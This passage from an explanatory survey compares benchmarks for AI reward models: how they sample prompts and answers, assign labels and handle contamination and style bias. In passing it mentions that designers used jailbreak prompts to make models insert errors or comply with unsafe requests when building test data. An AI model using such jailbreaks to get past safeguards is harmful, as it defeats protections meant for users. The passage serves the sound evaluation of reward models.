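| Ties | 102 | Written by the designers | All real requests |

The rule for factuality removed around 30% of the items. Two strong models are most likely to disagree about obscure or disputed facts, which are also where a user most needs the reward model to have favoured the accurate answer. In safety, the benchmark excludes categories where developers themselves disagree about what a chatbot should do. Zhao and colleagues found many political questions in WildChat, including whether Putin was right to invade Ukraine, and a benchmark that requires one correct answer cannot include them. Malik and colleagues were open about preferring items with defensible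 labels, but this means that a score of 84 on RewardBench 2 describes a reward model's accuracy only on questions that have an agreed answer.

### PPE: many languages, little danger

Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 Arena votes, weighted so that each of 20 strong models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, anything a Microsoft service flagged as containing personal information, and conversations OpenAI's moderation filter flagged as potentially harmful. They then took a subsample of 16,038 pairs from what was left, so the drop from 50,000 doesn't show how many votes the filters removed.

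The filter for personal information protects people who shared too much, but it also tends to remove the most personal requests, such as improving a CV or a letter to a landlord that includes both names. Editing or critiquing text that the user supplies is the most common kind of writing request in OpenAI's data, so this could be a large loss. Because of the moderation filter, the human-preference part of PPE contains very little evidence about when a chatbot should refuse, whereas a third of RMB's prompts concern harm. A difference between a reward model's results on the two benchmarks would therefore partly reflect the benchmarks' different policies on including dangerous requests.

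PPE's most obvious advantage over RMB is its range of languages. Its prompts come from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages, and 55% are in English, close to English's share of messages in WildChat. But English, Chinese, Russian, German, Korean and Japanese account for 13,671 pairs, which leaves 2,367 for at least 115 other languages, or about 20 each on average. For a reward model that is right 75% of the time, 20 pairs give a margin of error of 19 percentage points. PPE can show that a reward model is worse outside English, but it has too few pairs in most languages to show which ones the model handles badly.

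Arena voters also ask a lot of mathematical questions. Frick and colleagues count 2,564 mathematical prompts, or 16% of the set, whereas mathematical calculation makes up 3% of ChatGPT messages. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since OpenAI counts homework help as tutoring. People may also be more likely to ask a mathematical question when they want to compare two chatbots.

The other part of PPE takes its 2,555 prompts from five established tests rather than from chatbot users. The tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Frick and colleagues had each of four language models answer every sampled question 32 times. With a few exceptions, they discarded a question for a given model if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of that model's answers were correct. This removes questions where the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong,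 which would give a reward model almost nothing to choose between.

### Contamination

Contamination is overlap between a benchmark's items and the data used to train or select the models it tests. In its most direct form, memorisation, a reward model's training data include a preference pair from the benchmark, so a correct result on that pair shows only that the model has memorised it. If the training data include only the prompt, the advantage is smaller because the benchmark's answers and labels are still new to the model.

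RMB is exposed to the weaker form because its WildChat prompts were public before the benchmark existed. Hicke and Tomlinson note that developers have widely used WildChat to fine-tune models and build other benchmarks. PPE's borrowed test questions also carry the risk Malik and colleagues stress, because developers may later test the policy model on the same questions.

Malik and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing their prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and making sure none overlapped. The real requests lost at this step come from users who paste exam questions into a chatbot, which seems a small loss. Using unreleased conversations gives stronger protection, because nobody outside Ai2 could have trained on them. That protection weakens with time, since RewardBench 2 came out in 2025 and any reward model trained since then may have been trained on it. The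 later WildChat release also runs to July 2025, so it may include some of the same conversations unless Ai2 held them back, as it did with 14,743 conversations it reserved for another benchmark. The 450 safety prompts were never unseen, since they come from a dataset that was already public.

Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it, by testing many versions of a reward model and keeping the best. If a team trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of exactly 75%, and tests them on 1,865 prompts, each score has a standard error of about one point. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would on average be about 1.9 points above the true accuracy. Real versions share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but neighbouring models on leaderboards are often less than a point apart. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and, for each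 combination of starting model and training data, list the one that scored highest on their own benchmark.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, which uses new prompts, than on the first RewardBench. The drop doesn't prove that contamination raised the old scores, because the new test is also harder and makes the reward model choose among four answers instead of two. The order of the models barely changed across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. Their scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97, and the correlation with PPE's human preferences was 0.89. However, these models are a weak test of contamination because they shared a training recipe and nobody had tuned them to the old benchmark. Contamination is a greater concern for models whose developers had been watching the leaderboard.

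A reward model can also have an advantage on a benchmark that resembles its training data, even if it has seen none of the test items. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One trained on HelpSteer3 did well on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, but its accuracy fell substantially on a helpfulness dataset from Anthropic. The two datasets differ in their prompts, answer style and annotator instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. It does suggest that a reward model trained on Arena votes would have an advantage on PPE even if every pair were new to it.

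### Replacing the fixed set

Frick and colleagues point out that they can draw a new set of Arena votes at any time, which would largely undo any leakage and keep up with new models and changing tastes. They can also add any new test with checkable answers to the other part of PPE. But scores from different sets can't be compared directly, so someone has to run the older reward models again on each new set, and some of those models may no longer be available. A new set of votes also comes from the same kind of visitor and passes through the same filters, so it replaces leaked prompts without adding the CVs and letters missing from the old one.

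A more radical approach is to use the reward models themselves to choose the test pairs. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of prompts and unlabelled answers, finds the pairs of answers on which two reward models differ most, and collects judgments only on those. This is sound because two reward models can differ in accuracy only on pairs where they choose different winners, so labelling the other pairs would add nothing to the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of pairs and model A is right on three-quarters of those, A's overall accuracy is higher by 10% × (75% − 25%), or five percentage points.

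Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues first convert each model's scores to a range from 0 to 1:

s′ = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest and highest scores are those the model gave anywhere in the pool. For a prompt q with answers a₁ and a₂, the discrepancy between models A and B is then:

D = | [s′_A(q, a₁) − s′_A(q, a₂)] − [s′_B(q, a₁) − s′_B(q, a₂)] |

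Each square bracket shows how strongly one model prefers the first answer, with a negative number meaning that it prefers the second. In an invented example, A's scores in the pool run from −4 to 6 and B's from 0 to 40:

| Pair | A's scores | A's gap after conversion | B's scores | B's gap after conversion | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and −1 | +0.50 | 10 and 22 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
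| 2 | 3 and 1 | +0.20 | 18 and 22 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 5 and −4 | +0.90 | 20 and 18 | +0.05 | 0.85 |

If only one pair can be judged, the formula selects pair 3. But both models prefer the first answer in that pair and differ only in how strongly. Luo and colleagues award a win only if one model agrees with the judge and the other doesn't, so judging pair 3 wouldn't produce a winner, whereas judging pair 1, which has a slightly smaller discrepancy, would.

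### A reshuffled ranking

In the competition, Luo and colleagues compared 10 reward models. They drew 1,000 prompts and generated five answers to each, using language models from a pool of 20. For each of the 45 possible match-ups between reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancies between the two models. This gave them 450 pairs to label instead of all 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4, the LLM judge, picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the reward models from their wins.

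The result bears little resemblance to RewardBench 2. Seven of the ten models also appear in Malik and colleagues' list of top performers:

| Reward model | Rank in the competition | Agreement with the judge | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
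| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The model that leads RewardBench 2 came last on the other test. Across these seven models, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.32. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well some models handle unfamiliar material.

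Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the ranking stayed much the same over five runs with different prompts and answers, whereas choosing pairs at random gave unstable results. The judge doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Claude agreed with the majority vote of three language researchers on 94.5% of 200 selected pairs. This suggests that reward models disagree about many of the selected pairs, but that people can see quite easily which model is wrong.

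When two models choose opposite winners, the judge can agree with only one of them, so their average agreement is 50% however good they are. The average over all ten models is 49.9%, which is what we would expect if nearly every selected pair was of this kind. A score of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that a model is worse than guessing. It could be right on 95% of ordinary pairs even if the judge sided against it in most of its disagreements with the other nine models.

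The conversion to a common scale could also affect which model wins. If a model gives one extremely high score in the pool, the conversion makes the gaps between its other scores tiny. The formula then mostly selects the pairs on which the opposing model is most confident, and a decent model usually ranks those correctly. Some of the reshuffling could therefore reflect how widely each model spreads its scores.

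### Is the open world in the pool?

Luo and colleagues took their prompts from six existing tests, though they describe the pool as open-domain and the competition as a test of generalisation in open-world settings. The tests are MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming exercises), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and AlpacaEval (general instructions). A language model rewrote the prompts to be more varied and more complex. Rewriting makes it harder for a reward model to benefit from having memorised a question, which is an advantage over PPE's borrowed questions, but it doesn't turn exam questions into everyday requests. Only AlpacaEval resembles what people ask chatbots to do, and no prompt came straight from a log of such requests. The pool covers many subjects but fewer kinds of request than RMB, and it doesn't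 show how common each kind is in use.

Selecting the ten largest discrepancies in each match-up moves the test further from ordinary use, because these are extreme cases. The ranking also doesn't include an estimate of how often two models disagree. A model could win most of the mild disagreements, which are far more common, and still lose the competition. Extreme errors do matter, because a policy model in training drifts towards answers that the reward model badly overrates. But drawing disagreements at random and counting how common they are would better show which reward model is more accurate overall.

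If all ten models prefer the same wrong answer, the formula will miss the error. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to find failures, since reward models often share starting models and training data. For example, the four Skywork-Reward models built on Llama or Qwen in this competition could easily share some biases. A fixed benchmark with independent labels would catch an error that all the models make.

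Luo and colleagues also tested whether the selected pairs are useful for training. They fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose by 3.1 points, from 56.8 to 59.9. However, the six domain scores they list for the fine-tuned model average 58.0, which would make the gain 1.2 points. Its scores for mathematics and ties rose, while its score for focus fell by 5.4 points. These figures suggest that training on contested pairs improves a reward model's performance on ordinary items only slightly.

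The number of judgments required also limits the method. The number of match-ups grows with the square of the number of models, so 100 reward models, about as many as Malik and colleagues tested, would need 4,950 match-ups and 49,500 judgments, more than 26 times the number of prompts in RewardBench 2. A developer choosing among three or four finalists would need only 30 or 60 judgments, few enough for people to make. The developer could also replace the six tests with recent requests from their own users, which would give the competition the coverage that its published version lacks.

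## How are the competing answers produced and compared?

A reward model scores answers, so a benchmark has to sample answers as well as prompts. Every reward model will rank a correct answer to a programming question above an answer on an unrelated topic, but many won't rank it above code that fails only in rare cases.

A poor choice of answers can also let a reward model succeed for the wrong reason. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the mathematics pairs of the first RewardBench, the preferred answer often puts its final result in a box, while the rejected answer presents it differently. A reward model could therefore do well on these pairs by favoring boxed results, without assessing the mathematics.

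During training, a reward model compares many attempts by a single policy model. Benchmark designers don't know which policy model a developer will train, so they can't reproduce those attempts. Instead, they collect answers from many models, sample one model repeatedly, or produce bad answers on purpose.

### Many models, or one model many times

For RMB, Zhou and colleagues generated answers with 14 language models, chosen from the top to the bottom of the leaderboards of the time. Twelve of them, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to Vicuna-7B, answered the helpfulness prompts. This range of models produces a wide variety of mistakes without anyone having to write them deliberately. After scoring the answers, the researchers favoured pairs from different models, and none of the 10,067 helpfulness pairs contains two answers from the same model.

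Pairing answers from different models creates a shortcut. In pairs between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B, Gemini's answer is the chosen one 176 times out of 180. Zhou and colleagues published these counts for every match-up. Based on those counts, a rule that always picks the model with more wins in the match-up, without reading the answers, would be right on 73.1% of the helpfulness pairs, ahead of six of the 19 models they tested. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, since better models do write better answers. But a reward model could get much of the same accuracy by recognising a strong model's polish, which helps little when every answer comes from the same policy model.

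The mix of models can also bias the comparison. Malik and colleagues gave reward models answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models ranked the output of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with answers mostly from Llama models would therefore give reward models built on Llama a small advantage. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models, partly to avoid this bias.

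PPE's correctness tests avoid both problems because Frick and colleagues compare only answers from the same model to the same question, using 32 answers per question. The right and wrong answers therefore share a style, and the errors are ones the model actually makes.

Even the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, preferred the correct answer in only 69% of these pairs, averaged over the five tests. A baseline that favours longer answers scored 46% overall and only 31% on the programming test MBPP Plus, where wrong programs evidently tend to be longer. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44% on the same programming pairs, which is worse than guessing.

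Having 32 answers also lets Frick and colleagues measure how accuracy changes with the number of answers available. For every K from 1 to 32, they draw K answers at random, take the one the reward model scores highest, and record how often it is correct. With a good reward model, accuracy rises as K grows. On MBPP Plus, many of the curves show over-optimisation, which pairs alone wouldn't reveal. As K grew, the reward model became more likely to select a wrong answer that it had overrated.

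The method depends on automatic checks, so it can't test tact or clarity. It also misses mistakes that a model makes nearly every time, because it usually drops questions with fewer than 4 correct answers out of 32.

### Mistakes made to order

Malik and colleagues have some evidence for Frick and colleagues' objection that deliberately spoiled answers differ from ordinary mistakes. For the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik's team collected ordinary wrong answers and also told models to add subtle errors. Reward models scored lowest when all the wrong answers were ordinary ones, so they seem to be better at spotting planted errors. Because ordinary errors alone yielded too few items, the final set mixes 213 ordinary answers with 269 containing planted errors.

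This shortage will probably get worse as language models improve. For the safety domain, most recent models refused when they should have, so Malik and colleagues had to use weaker models and trick others into complying.

The focus domain produces rejected answers by altering the prompt rather than the answer. A language model slightly rewrites the user's request, and the replies to the rewritten versions become the rejected answers. For example, when a user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected answers covered its effects on international relations, its environmental impact and American public opinion. Each may be a good essay, so a reward model that checks only for fluency will fail. But the method tests only for replies that stray from the question, so a reply that addresses the question but argues badly would not appear among the rejected answers.

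Planting errors does let designers choose where each one appears. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) inserts a false or harmful passage at different points in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, to test whether reward models miss errors deep in a long text. Nobody could collect enough natural errors at exactly the right depths for this test. *Aligning Agents via Planning* combines real mistakes by AI agents, errors introduced by rule (such as a wrong budget figure), and small edits that damage an otherwise excellent attempt.

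| How the wrong answers arise | Example | What the test would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many models answer the prompt | RMB | Small differences between two attempts by the same model |
| One model answers many times | PPE's correctness tests | Errors typical of other models, errors the model almost always makes, and faults no automatic check can find |
| Someone plants the error or alters the request | RewardBench 2's focus domain | Errors the designers didn't think of |

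### Setting content against style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by a suspicion that reward models were rewarding presentation. In its opening example, a reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, got 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the description wrong, and it got 4.47. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong description raised its score to 4.66.

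The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors. People then checked the errors. For code and mathematics, they sampled GPT-4o several times and kept one right and one wrong answer, so the wrong answers contain errors GPT-4o made without being told to. The rejected safety answers are either needless refusals from GPT-4o, which was instructed to be overly cautious, or harmful replies from a model without safeguards.

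They then separated content from style. GPT-4o's usual answers are detailed and use Markdown, the simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points. Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting to make a plain version, and summarise that to make a short one. Three versions of the chosen answer against three of the rejected answer give nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Rejected: short | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, with Markdown |
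|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the richer style in an easy comparison, while the wrong answer has it in a hard one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that judges content should score well on all three levels, whereas one that relies on length or formatting will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

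Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models are biased towards answers with a richer style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the nearly 40 models they tested, preferred the correct answer in 89.0% of comparisons when that answer had the richer style (easy), 74.7% when the styles matched (normal) and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the richer style (hard). These percentages correspond to odds of about 8 to 1, 3 to 1 and slightly less than 1 to 1. By this rough calculation from averages over four domains, a richer style changed the odds by a factor of about three, which is similar to the effect of being correct.

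The same model's accuracy on hard comparisons was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, even though the short and long versions differ much less in length in those domains than in chat. In code, the short correct answers average 503 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 658, compared with 40 and 489 in chat. Presumably the model's scores barely separated correct code from incorrect code, so a small difference in style was enough to determine which answer scored higher.

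Some models had the opposite bias. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests that it favoured plain answers. Its overall average of 64.8% doesn't show this difference. The normal comparisons aren't perfectly matched, because in chat the detailed wrong answers are about 15% longer than the detailed correct ones. This puts any reward model that favours longer answers at a disadvantage.

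These scores are two years old, but researchers still use the hard comparisons. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses them alongside a more natural set of Arena votes, in which people preferred an answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests length separately, using school mathematics problems with two versions of each correct answer, one minimal and one averaging 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should reject the wrong answer equally often with either version. The paper identifies where some reward models represent length internally and removes that signal, which closes the gap between the two rejection rates without lowering the models' baseline accuracy.

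### One rival or several

Every comparison so far involves two answers, and the usual measure is pairwise accuracy. As a formula:

pairwise accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) > r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ)]

N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. A best-of-N test gives the winning answer several rivals and awards a point only if it beats them all:

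best-of-N accuracy = (1/M) × Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[r(xᵢ, winnerᵢ) > r(xᵢ, loserᵢⱼ)]

M is the number of lists, and j runs over the losing answers in each. The product Π is 1 only if every comparison is right.

A reward model that scores at random picks the correct answer 50% of the time from two answers and 25% of the time from four, the format RewardBench 2 uses outside its ties domain. If a reward model were right on 80% of pairs and its errors were independent, it would score the correct answer above all three incorrect ones 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time.

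Errors usually aren't independent, because the winner has a single score that counts in all three comparisons. If that score is unusually high, the winner will probably beat everyone. The last column of the table allows for this by assuming that scores vary in a bell curve around each answer's quality and that the three rivals are equally good:

| Accuracy on pairs | Three rivals, independent errors | Three rivals, one score per answer |
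|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% |

According to the table, a model that scores 90% with one competing answer would score 12 to 17 points lower with three, even if no answer were harder to judge. That could account for much of the 20-point drop in scores from the first RewardBench to RewardBench 2.

On RMB's helpfulness sets, GPT-4o scored 0.815 on pairs and 0.639 on best-of-N lists, which contain two to five losing answers each. If errors were independent, 0.815 on pairs would become 0.66 against two losing answers, 0.54 against three and 0.36 against five. The 0.639 is therefore what we would expect from an average of about 2.2 losing answers, and it can't be compared directly with the 51% above, which is for three.

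GPT-4o acted as an LLM judge here, comparing the winner with each loser separately, so its errors may be closer to independent. A judge that chose at random in each comparison would prefer the winner to all three losers only 12.5% of the time, while a reward model scoring at random would rank the winner first 25% of the time. This may help explain why LLM judges' scores fell more than reward models' scores between pairs and lists, by 19.1 points against 16.7 on helpfulness and 22.2 against 15.8 on harmlessness. It doesn't fully explain the difference, since the judge Mistral-Large and the reward model Eurus-RM-7B have almost identical scores on both helpfulness tests.

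Zhou and colleagues conclude that best-of-N discriminates better between models than pairwise comparison because its scores are more spread out. On helpfulness, the standard deviation across models is 0.121 for best-of-N and 0.076 for pairwise comparison. But requiring the best answer to beat several rivals instead of one widens the differences between models even if the test adds no new information. With 2.2 rivals and independent errors, a standard deviation of 0.076 around an accuracy of 75% would grow to about 0.118. The two tests also rank models in nearly the same order on helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.93.

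The argument is stronger for harmlessness, where the correlation is 0.65 and Gemini 1.5 Pro falls from 66.1% on pairs to 29.9% on lists. However, each of the two Skywork critic models has the same harmlessness score on pairs as on lists, 61.4% for one and 57.8% for the other. The paper treats this as a sign of their potential, but an error in the table seems more likely.

### How hard should the comparisons be?

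A benchmark can't separate reward models that all score 98%, so designers look for pairs of answers that are hard to rank. In RMB, each answer has a rating from 1 to 5, and Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs whose ratings differ by less than 2.5. They also balanced the numbers of pairs with small and large gaps, so the mix doesn't reflect how often each occurs in practice. Luo and colleagues instead select the answers on which reward models disagree most.

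Labels are less certain when the two answers have similar ratings. When Zhou and colleagues had two language models judge each pair ten times, the verdicts were less consistent for these pairs. Human annotators agreed with one another on 66% of the pairs with the least consistent verdicts and 79% of those with the most consistent.

Removing easy comparisons also removes the chance to catch gross errors. If a reward model gave its highest scores to pages of repeated phrases, a benchmark without such pages would not reveal the error, but a policy model could well learn to produce them during training.

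PPE's filter has a similar gap. It normally drops a question as too easy if 31 of a model's 32 answers are right. But if the reward model gives its highest score to the one wrong answer, best-of-32 sampling returns a wrong answer to a question that the policy model almost always gets right. This is one of the most damaging errors a reward model can make, and the benchmark misses it when the filter drops the question.

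A third of RM-Bench's comparisons are hard, and in chat some of those pair a short correct answer with a wrong one about 12 times as long. Two answers from one policy model to the same prompt will rarely differ so much, so the normal comparisons are probably closest to those a reward model scores early in training. The hard ones measure a weakness that training may later exploit. A reward model with 46.6% accuracy on them isn't necessarily wrong about half the time in use.

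A benchmark's difficulty also becomes outdated quickly. The answers in RMB come from models that were current or already old in 2024, and policy models have improved greatly since then. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding answers from newer models.

### Comparing scores across prompts

All these tests compare answers to the same prompt, so they wouldn't detect a reward model that gave extra points to every answer about tax. A developer using that model to filter training data would see the effect, because it would select too many answers about tax.

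To measure how much such shifts between prompts matter, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They generated 12 more answers to each prompt and subtracted the reward model's average score for those 12 from its score for each of the four rated answers. This doesn't change how the four answers to a prompt rank against each other. They then selected the top 30% of all the answers twice, first by the original scores and then by the adjusted ones.

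The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The largest fall was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Half of its selection changed, and the answers that came in had an average rating of 2.65, against 3.31 for those that dropped out:

0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33

Answers selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection, so a loss of 0.33 removes most of the benefit of filtering. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also did worse after the subtraction. Some prompts in HelpSteer received better answers than others, and the original scores partly reflected that.

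So the raw scores contain useful information about differences between prompts, but they aren't a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set cut-offs that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, and these kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset, the same cut-offs kept 46% to 60% of the answers for five of the six models. A developer who reuses a cut-off on new data could therefore keep a very different share of the answers.

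It isn't clear how much this matters for the finished policy model. Only one person rated each HelpSteer answer, so the ratings are noisy. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained some policy models on data filtered with the original scores and others on data filtered with the adjusted scores. The two selections overlapped only partly, but the resulting models did equally well when judged by LLMs, and neither clearly beat the starting model.

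## Who or what decides which answer is better?

Suppose a user types: "My boiler broke on Monday and my landlord isn't replying. Write him a message in under 80 words." Answer A takes 62 words to describe the fault politely and ask for a repair date. Answer B does the same more firmly in 110 words, threatens a complaint to the council, and cites a legal deadline that doesn't exist. Answer C is just "Please fix the boiler." In this invented example, the result depends on the labelling method:

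| Labelling method | Likely result | What the label means | Requests it can label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user votes (PPE) | B beats A | The user liked it more | Anything visitors ask |
| An LLM judge scores each answer against criteria (RMB) | A and B tie, and both beat C | It meets more of the criteria | Anything for which the judge can list sensible criteria |
| A program checks the answer (PPE's correctness tests) | A and C pass, B fails | It is correct, or follows a rule | Maths, code, questions with known answers, format rules |
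| Automatic labels plus human review (RewardBench 2) | Depends on the domain | It is correct by that domain's rule | Requests with an answer that reviewers can defend |

### Votes by users

PPE's votes came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who had no written criteria, and the labels record their choices without the reasons. Our user may well vote for B, because it sounds more likely to get a reply and they don't know the deadline is made up.

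Voting works for advice, jokes and letters, where no reference answer exists. The voter also wrote the prompt, so they know what they wanted, while an outside annotator would have to guess. The voters are volunteers, so the main costs are running the website and generating the answers.

The 6,120 people in PPE supplied 16,038 labels, about 2.6 each, with only one vote per comparison. Frick and colleagues rely on the size of the set to reduce the effect of individual quirks. This helps when measuring a reward model's overall accuracy, but it can't make any single label more reliable or remove a bias that most voters share. The researchers also leave out votes for a tie when they calculate accuracy, so a reward model gets no credit for recognising that two answers are equally good.

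### An LLM judge with criteria for each prompt

Zhou and colleagues labelled RMB with GPT-4 Turbo in two steps. They first gave the model a general description of helpfulness and had it list up to five key features of a very helpful answer to the prompt, in order of importance. For the landlord message, it might list naming the fault, asking for a repair date, staying under 80 words, sounding firm but polite, and warning of what the tenant will do next.

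The judge then scored each answer separately. An answer gets 1 if it has none of the features, 2 if it has one or two, and otherwise one point per feature. Half points are allowed. Answer A lacks the warning and B is too long, so both get 4, while C gets 2. RMB allows a gap of up to 2.5 points between paired answers, so A and B could each be paired with C, but not with each other, because their scores are equal. The false deadline lowers B's score only if the judge listed accuracy as a feature.

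The scale also doesn't account for the features' order of importance. An answer that misses the main point but has the other four features gets a 4 and beats an answer that has only the three most important features.

For harmful requests, the judge lists the features of a harmless answer instead. This lets RMB rank two safe answers, which a simple check for refusal couldn't do. For example, when a question is about someone's private information, a bare refusal scores lower than one that also offers appropriate guidance.

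Listing key features before scoring seems to help GPT-4 judge answers. On pairs where three human annotators had all made the same choice, GPT-4 agreed with them on helpfulness 84.7% of the time when it listed features first and 76.0% when it didn't. But unanimous pairs are probably easier. In a broader check of 200 pairs, the annotators saw GPT-4's key features, plus five from Claude 3 Opus, and chose the five they thought mattered most. People who have just read the judge's criteria are more likely to agree with its verdict.

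The main attraction of using a language model to label answers is the price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of labelling a pair of summaries at $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with human annotators. At those rates, labelling each of RMB's 17,131 pairs would cost about $1,000 in total with GPT-4 and $11,500 with human annotators. For the simpler job of sorting TikTok comments for hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.001 per label with GPT-5.2 and $0.083 with people.

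Using LLM judges brings savings but also consistent biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five LLM judges with two human annotators on 30 pairs in which one answer used Markdown and the other was plain prose. The annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, and four of the five judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, a large difference, though the human sample is tiny.

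An LLM judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. On PPE's maths pairs, Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 86% of the time with the prompt from the benchmark Arena-Hard and only 63% with the one from AlpacaEval. A benchmark designer's choice of prompt may affect the judge's accuracy more than the choice of model.

### Automatic checks

A word counter would reject answer B with almost no effort. PPE's correctness tests also check answers automatically, using the unit tests or answer-matching rules that came with each of the five benchmarks it borrows. Nobody had to read the 81,760 answers, although someone had to write the rules and reference answers first.

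A word counter can't detect that A is more useful than C, and nobody has a program that can. Most open-ended questions have no reference answer, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls writing rules to assess the answers "extremely challenging".

A check of the final answer can also pass bad reasoning, such as when a model writes nonsense and then guesses the right letter on a multiple-choice question. Frick and colleagues give this as one reason for usually dropping questions that a model gets right less than 10% of the time. They also assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This seems safe for exam questions but doubtful for format rules, since most tenants would rather send an excellent message of 81 words than answer C.

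### RewardBench 2's mixture

Malik and colleagues used a different method in each domain and concentrated their human checks on some of them:

| Domain | How answers got their labels | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475 prompts) | GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to pick the same answer as the most accurate | A sample |
| Precise instruction following (160) | A program tested the added instruction | Every item |
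| Mathematics (183) | The models' most common answer counted as correct, and a small Llama model matched the others against it | Every item |
| Safety (450) | GPT-4o applied a rubric for each type of request | Every item |
| Focus (495) | Replies to the original prompt were chosen, and replies to altered prompts were rejected | The method, not each item |
| Ties (102) | The designers wrote the items with help from AI models | Every item |

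People therefore checked 895 of the 1,865 items (48%) individually. The six domains count equally, so the four fully checked ones make up two-thirds of the overall score.

In mathematics, the automatic steps weren't reliable enough to use alone. Answers to users' questions differed in units or rounding, which causes errors in a program that looks for an exact match, and the small Llama model also made mistakes. The most common answer can also be wrong if the models make the same mistake.

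For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues addressed the problem of answers like C. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so a poor answer that follows the rule is less likely to be compared with an excellent one that breaks it. Reviewers then confirmed that following the rule hadn't spoiled the answer. The team also removed the strictest rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because they lowered the quality of the answers too much.

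The landlord request, without its word limit, would probably go in the focus domain. The rejected answers might then be a message to a plumber and a complaint to the council, so a reward model could pick the right answer based only on who the message is for. Labelling takes little work because each answer's label follows from how the answer was made. But if the rewritten prompt used to produce a rejected answer is too close to the original, that answer may still address the user's question well, and nobody checked each item for this.

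When a benchmark combines human and model judgments, human review is the expensive part. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that assess AI agents using a computer, three annotators labelled each item and senior researchers settled disagreements. Including a second check of the hardest items, this took about 800 hours. Specialists cost more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) values the lawyers' time behind 3,069 judgments of legal documents at about $48,500, or $16 each. Specialist benchmarks such as *LegalRewardBench* therefore often have a model score the answers first, and keep only the pairs on which a human reviewer agrees with the model.

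### When the judge is related to the models it tests

If an LLM judge sets the labels, a reward model's accuracy measures how often it agrees with that judge. This becomes circular when the tested model is related to the judge, because the two may make the same mistakes, which the benchmark would count as correct.

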